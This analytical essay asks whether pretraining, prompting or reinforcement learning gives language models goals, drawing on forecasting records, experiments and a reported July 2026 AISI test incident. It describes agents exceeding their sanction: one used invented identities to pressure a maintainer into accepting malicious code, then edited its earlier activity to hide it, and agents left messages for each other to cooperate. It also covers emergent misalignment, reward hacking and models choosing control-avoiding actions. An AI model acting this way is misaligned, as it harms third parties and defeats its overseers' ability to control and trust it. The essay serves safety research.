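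Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so his comparison is less systematic than the institute's scoring of its tournament. But he also mentions successes, such as the widespread expectation that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment. Some people overestimated progress rather than underestimating it. Todd found company leaders slightly too optimistic, and the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, admits that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. Its estimate of the speedup in late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

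Forecasters underestimated test scores, and AI has become capable faster than most of them expected. Anyone who thinks only a very capable predictor could form goals should therefore expect such predictors sooner. But the record contains no scored forecasts about whether prediction training gives a model goals, so it offers no evidence that people underestimate that chance. Raising every estimate for A because of the errors on test scores would be a mistake.

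### From test scores to hidden goals

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with short deadlines. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that they could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Even so, 300 days is less than a year. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, then adjust a little for the present case. But they have no list of large predictors, some with goals and some without, from which to calculate a starting figure for A.

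The tournament's organisers, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome are hard to find. The results so far justify the warning. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, so giving more weight to the best scorers would not settle which side was right. In the 2025 predictions that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 also scored about the same as those who expected it later.

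A forecaster can be right about most of the steps in an argument and wrong about its conclusion. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated when AGI would arrive from how fast computing power was growing and guesses about how much of it AGI would need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the report's assumptions held up remarkably well, but that its forecast of the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late. Cotra came third out of 421 in the 2025 forecasting survey, when she had more information and the questions were much easier to check.

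It may never be clear who was right about A. One of the 2025 questions was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and the organisers couldn't score it because OpenAI removed the category. The institute's panel avoids a similar problem with AGI by predicting when more than half of its own members will agree that AGI exists. The members could vote on A too, but they would be judging something that a model might conceal.

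Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a particular predictor has a goal of its own. A test detects such goals 60% of the time when they exist, and wrongly reports one 5% of the time when they don't. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%.

If the test indicates a goal, the probability rises to about 57%. Either result is informative, but neither is enough to mark the forecast right or wrong, whereas a published benchmark score would be. In practice, researchers also wouldn't know the test's error rates, because measuring them would require predictors already known to have hidden goals.

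Organisers could instead score people on narrower claims, such as that by the end of 2028 two independent teams will report that a large model trained only by prediction steers unrelated conversations towards the same outcome. The answer would also be "no" if nobody had trained or tested a suitable model, so the question should count only if somebody does both. Anyone who did well on many such questions would deserve somewhat more weight on A.

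AI systems could answer large numbers of these questions cheaply. One won the Metaculus Cup, a major forecasting competition, in September 2026, and Astral Codex Ten judges that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions. The institute's experts also said that an AI forecaster prompted to adopt the view that AI will advance quickly gives higher numbers on every AI question instead of working out what that view implies. The language models behind these systems have probably learned from the same essays as the human respondents, so a hundred of their answers about A might add very little independent evidence.

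## What the models built since show

Researchers can also test the three readings by experimenting on trained models. Base models, which have only been pretrained, are the most useful for testing reading A, that prediction training alone gives a model goals about the outside world. Most models that people use have also had later training, so experiments on them are better evidence about reading B, in which a predictor acts because of a prompt or scaffolding, or reading C, in which reinforcement learning produces the agent.

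### A game against an earlier self

A video recommender can raise its score by learning what its users like or by changing what they like. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) designed small tests to find out which learning methods lead a system to change its own future inputs.

The main test is a repeated prisoner's dilemma that a system plays against itself at earlier and later steps. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises its reward at the next step. Suppose it earns 1 point whenever it defects, plus 3 points whenever it cooperated in the step before. Defecting always adds a point at the current step, so a system that considers only the current step will always defect and earn 1 point a step. One that always cooperates will earn 3. A system fails the test if it cooperates when its training is meant to make it consider only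 the current step.

Some systems did fail, and one cause was meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the system learns. If that process compares whole runs of the game, it will favour settings that lead to cooperation, because those runs score higher. Krueger later noted that this can happen even when the inner learning is supervised. In a simulated recommender, Krueger and colleagues also found that strong meta-learners improved their results by changing the users. Pretraining on a fixed file has no such outer process, but a company runs a similar one if it picks its next training recipe based on how customers responded to its last model.

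Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, also failed sometimes, even when set to ignore future rewards. It can fail without any planning. In the example above, a learner that happened to cooperate for a while would record about 3 points a step, and one that defected for a while would record about 1. A learner that ignored its previous move would therefore assign cooperating a higher value. So failing the test shows that a system influences its own future, but not that it plans.

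In a November 2023 post, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, Krueger suggested trying the test on language models. He thought pretraining should produce a model that passes, but that a mesa-optimizer or simple imitation of people who plan ahead might make it fail. The post reported no results.

It is hard to tell a language model what it is playing for. A prompt could explain the rules, but a model that then cooperated might only be writing what a far-sighted player would do. Krueger preferred to give the model some reinforcement learning that rewards only the current step. If it still cooperated, he would consider that fairly strong evidence that it was malign. But some short-sighted learning methods fail the test by themselves, so the added training could have caused the cooperation. Giving the same training to a network with no pretraining would help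 rule this out.

The discussion of the post included two ideas for telling a model's own behaviour from imitation. Researchers could look for behaviour that appears across a surprisingly wide range of prompts, or run the test in an invented language, where the model has fewer human examples to copy. Krueger also pointed out that the 2020 paper is probably in the training data, so a capable model might recognise the test.

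### Measuring a goal nobody specified

MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, which gave the mouse a score for running towards the cheese, also has a version for systems whose goals are unknown. It uses whichever goal, from a family of possible goals, best predicts the system's choices. Researchers could calculate this score from a record of a model's past behaviour. Each choice between four options can add at most ln 4, or about 1.39, to the score, so a hundred such choices could add at most about 139. Researchers would therefore have many more chances to detect a hidden goal in a long record than in a short one.

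Somebody still has to decide which goals belong in the family. If it contains every conceivable goal, one of them will fit any consistent behaviour, however pointless. Imitation is also a problem here, because a base model that continues a salesman's emails will appear to pursue sales, and a high score wouldn't show whether the goal was the model's or the salesman's.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how well models pursue goals that people give them, by comparing a model's performance on a whole task with what its separate abilities should allow. For example, if a model gets each half of a two-part job right 90% of the time when tested on that half alone, it should complete 81% of whole jobs, provided the halves are independent and it fully uses its abilities. A result of 60% would suggest that it isn't fully using them. Most of the models tested,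 from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed. That is mild evidence against the convergent rationality thesis, because it suggests that models can become very capable without doing all they can to reach a goal. However, models have improved a lot since then, and those tested were finished products, not base models.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. The agent coped well when the researchers changed its surroundings without making the task harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals could affect its behaviour. The researchers also looked for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned, using probes, simple programs that try to read a particular piece of information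 from a network's internal activity. They knew which goal to look for because they had set it, whereas someone testing reading A would have to train a probe to find a goal that nobody had chosen.

### Stories about AI

Cohen and Hutter argue that prediction training steadily removes differences between a model and the people it imitates. If so, better base models should behave more like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds this pattern in a large collection of psychology experiments. In the Qwen family, for example, each new generation of base models tended to match human behaviour better than the last. This is weak evidence against A, because a model could match people closely in ordinary experiments and still differ from them in the rare situations where a hidden goal would matter.

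The most direct experiment on pretraining tests whether training a predictor on text about badly behaved AI makes it behave badly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights each, changing only what the training text contained about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed the documents that discussed AI or described menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, roughly 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's invented documents and well in the other's.

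Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one that would help an AI survive, gain resources or avoid control. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the AI's own values. The prompts told the models they were AI assistants. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the other 1,503 tested whether the effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any later training.

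| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the 45% for ordinary text doesn't show a general preference for the bad action. The rise to 51% could mean the model had lost a slight preference for the good one, and that rise didn't carry over to the other scenarios. The falls to 31% and 9% are more convincing because they are larger and did carry over. Training was too expensive for Tice and colleagues to repeat each run from different random starting points, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

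These results support part of the character destiny argument, in which a model comes to believe that it is writing the origin story of a superintelligent AI and acts out the ending. What a predictor writes for an AI character seems to depend on what it has read about AI. But in the argument the model comes to its belief by itself, while in the experiment the prompt told it that it was an AI. The experiment therefore doesn't test Cohen and Hutter's main objection, that a model wouldn't normally come to believe such a thing. A small proportion of encouraging stories also removed most of the bad answers, so the ending isn't fixed. The results are therefore better evidence for reading B, where a prompt selects a character, than for reading A.

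Choosing an answer is also very different from acting. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak to use tools or work as agents. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) explain why answers might not match actions. In a typical written scenario, a model reads that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it would. A real agent in that position might receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a list of files and a cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to work out that the email was about its own replacement, and nobody would give it two answers to choose from. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that the answers are unlikely to be a good guide to how agents behave, although they call their evidence preliminary.

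### Learning from recorded behaviour

The purest case of reading B would be an agent trained only on records of people at work. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, is somewhat similar. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares Centaur and four general models with 175 people on a game in which players choose which of six potions to brew and then try to discover the recipe. Each model played 50 times.

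People tended to explore gradually, and different people chose different goals. Most models either stuck to one solution once they found it or did surprisingly badly, and none fully matched the human players. Centaur often needed several attempts to produce a valid choice. Training on human decisions evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will choose goals as people do in an unfamiliar task. Molinaro and colleagues didn't test for aims beyond the game, so the difference doesn't suggest that Centaur had any.

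Supervised training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make otherwise well-behaved models broadly hostile, even though the examples contain nothing about harming people in general. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compares models before training on bad trivia answers or bad code, after that training, and after further training to correct it. When asked about their goals and intentions, the misaligned models sometimes expressed a desire for power, hostility to humans or a willingness to deceive. The models also rated their own harmfulness. The average self-rating was 0.62 after training on bad trivia answers and 0.36 after training on bad code, compared with close to zero for the original models.

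Across 15 models, the harmful intentions a model expressed had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how harmful its answers were. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models can report their own aims, because the 15 include original, misaligned and corrected versions, and anything that distinguished a misaligned model from the others would produce a high correlation. A model could also describe itself as hostile and give hostile answers because it is playing a hostile character.

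Emergent misalignment partly resembles reading A, because the hostility appears in response to prompts unrelated to code or trivia. The hostility also comes from a supervised stage of training. However, the original models included GPT-4.1, a finished assistant, so the bad examples may have altered something earlier reinforcement learning had produced. Repeating the experiment on a base model would avoid this problem.

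There is also some evidence that the bad examples bring out a character the model had already learned in pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Hubinger's observation that features inside the affected models seem to be linked to misaligned personas. He warned that the problem could become far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman AI, because writing about such systems is much more negative. Tice and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment by adding their encouraging documents to the pretraining text, but this didn't work.

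### The July 2026 incident

AI agents have now acted on the outside world in ways that nobody wanted. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated computer network. AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models. In ten of the attempts, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

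Nine of the ten were among 43 attempts by Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was among 35 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models took no such action in their 44 attempts. The attempts weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same task, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

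In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

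Persuading the maintainer was useful to the agent only because of what the maintainer would then do, so this was an agent that acts on the world by any reasonable definition. But AISI had given it the goal. According to AISI, the agent was trying to solve the task and kept looking for other routes when the intended one was difficult. A faulty prompt had led some agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules, but others broke the rules despite having all the instructions they needed.

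A follow-up by AISI (2026) investigated how failures of alignment had contributed to the attack. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its progress up to the attack, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. Telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test didn't reduce the rate of attacks. When asked, the model agreed that attacking would be harmful. Its answers would therefore have given little warning of its actions, which is the kind of mismatch Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young warn about.

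Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. These replays started partway through the task, so the 83% isn't an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack when starting the task afresh.

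None of this shows what prediction training alone would do. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing difficult tasks, which could have made Mythos 5 more persistent. But people have written a great deal about hackers who plant malicious code and pose as somebody else, so a pure predictor asked to continue the log of an attack might produce similar steps, which the scaffolding would then carry out. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to run the base version of Mythos 5 in the same scaffolding. Even that might not be enough, because a base model that attacked nobody might have been unable to keep working on the task for long enough.

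### Why the stages are hard to separate

Finished models are becoming less like their base models, which makes it harder to study a finished model and allow for the effects of its later training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* finds that later training moves models away from human behaviour, and that the gap has grown in newer generations. The gap is largest in experiments on reasoning and language. The paper suggests this is because base models reproduce human biases in reasoning, while later training rewards correct answers and so removes those biases.

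Later training can also reverse the effects of pretraining. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same further training, using example conversations and comparisons between better and worse answers. Before this training, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI chose the bad action more often than the one trained on ordinary text. Afterwards it did so less often, so comparing only the finished models would give the wrong idea of which base model behaved worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to correct.

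In other cases the effects of the stages combine. A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, summarised in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that models which learned to reward hack, or get a high score without properly doing the task, could become misaligned more generally. After standard alignment training, they behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when working as agents. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers used documents like those in pretraining to break the association between reward hacking and being bad. Both stages contributed, because the models learned to cheat from training by results and learned to associate cheating with being bad from text.

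Testing base models directly would avoid these complications, but reinforcement learning has indirectly influenced recent base models too. Their training text includes output from earlier assistants and agents that were trained with reinforcement learning. Even in Tice and colleagues' experiment, other AI models wrote the extra documents. People are also more likely to publish an agent's program if it works, so a base model trained on published programs learns partly from other models' outputs that people selected for their results.

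The July incident shows how an agent's behaviour could reach a later model's training data. AISI and the software site GitHub removed the material the agents had left online, but detailed reports of what the agents did are still public. A model trained on those reports might later do something similar, and it would be hard to tell whether that model was pursuing a goal of its own or copying Mythos 5.

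Researchers could train a model only on text written before chatbots became common. This would exclude nearly all the output of modern agents, but it would also leave less text to learn from, so the model might not be capable enough for the test to be informative. They could instead filter recent text, but Tice and colleagues' filter wouldn't be enough, because it looks for documents about AI and would let through a recipe or a computer program written by AI.

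### Results that would separate the readings

A base model that steers many unrelated conversations towards the same outcome in the outside world would be good evidence for reading A. The evidence would be stronger if the model's training text contained little AI writing and few stories about scheming machines, and if the effect also appeared in an invented language. A stronger effect in larger base models would support the view that scale is responsible.

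Evidence against A would require many tests on capable base models. If a base model made 43 independent attempts, as many as Mythos 5 made, with no unwanted actions, that would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates of unwanted action above about 7%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean attempts. A deceptive model might pass all of them, so researchers would also want to examine its internals.

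Researchers could test reading B by changing what a base model's actions do. Suppose a model with scaffolding has to free up space on a computer, but the usual command for deleting old files now only copies them. The instructions explain this and give a new command that does delete files. A model that chooses its outputs for their effects should switch to the new command, while one that is only copying familiar sessions would probably keep using the old one. If capable base models understood the instructions when questioned about them but still used the old command, that would count against B.

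Today's agents leave little doubt that, as C holds, reinforcement learning can turn a pretrained model into an agent, but it is less clear how much of their agency comes from that training. To find out, developers could train two copies of the same base model, one by reinforcement learning and the other on records of people doing the same tasks, without selecting those records by how well the model itself had performed. They could then compare the copies once both were equally good at the tasks. If only the copy trained by reinforcement learning pursued its goals in ways nobody had intended, reinforcement learning would be the likely cause. If both did so about equally often, imitation would be enough to explain it, and avoiding reinforcement learning would offer less protection than many people hope.
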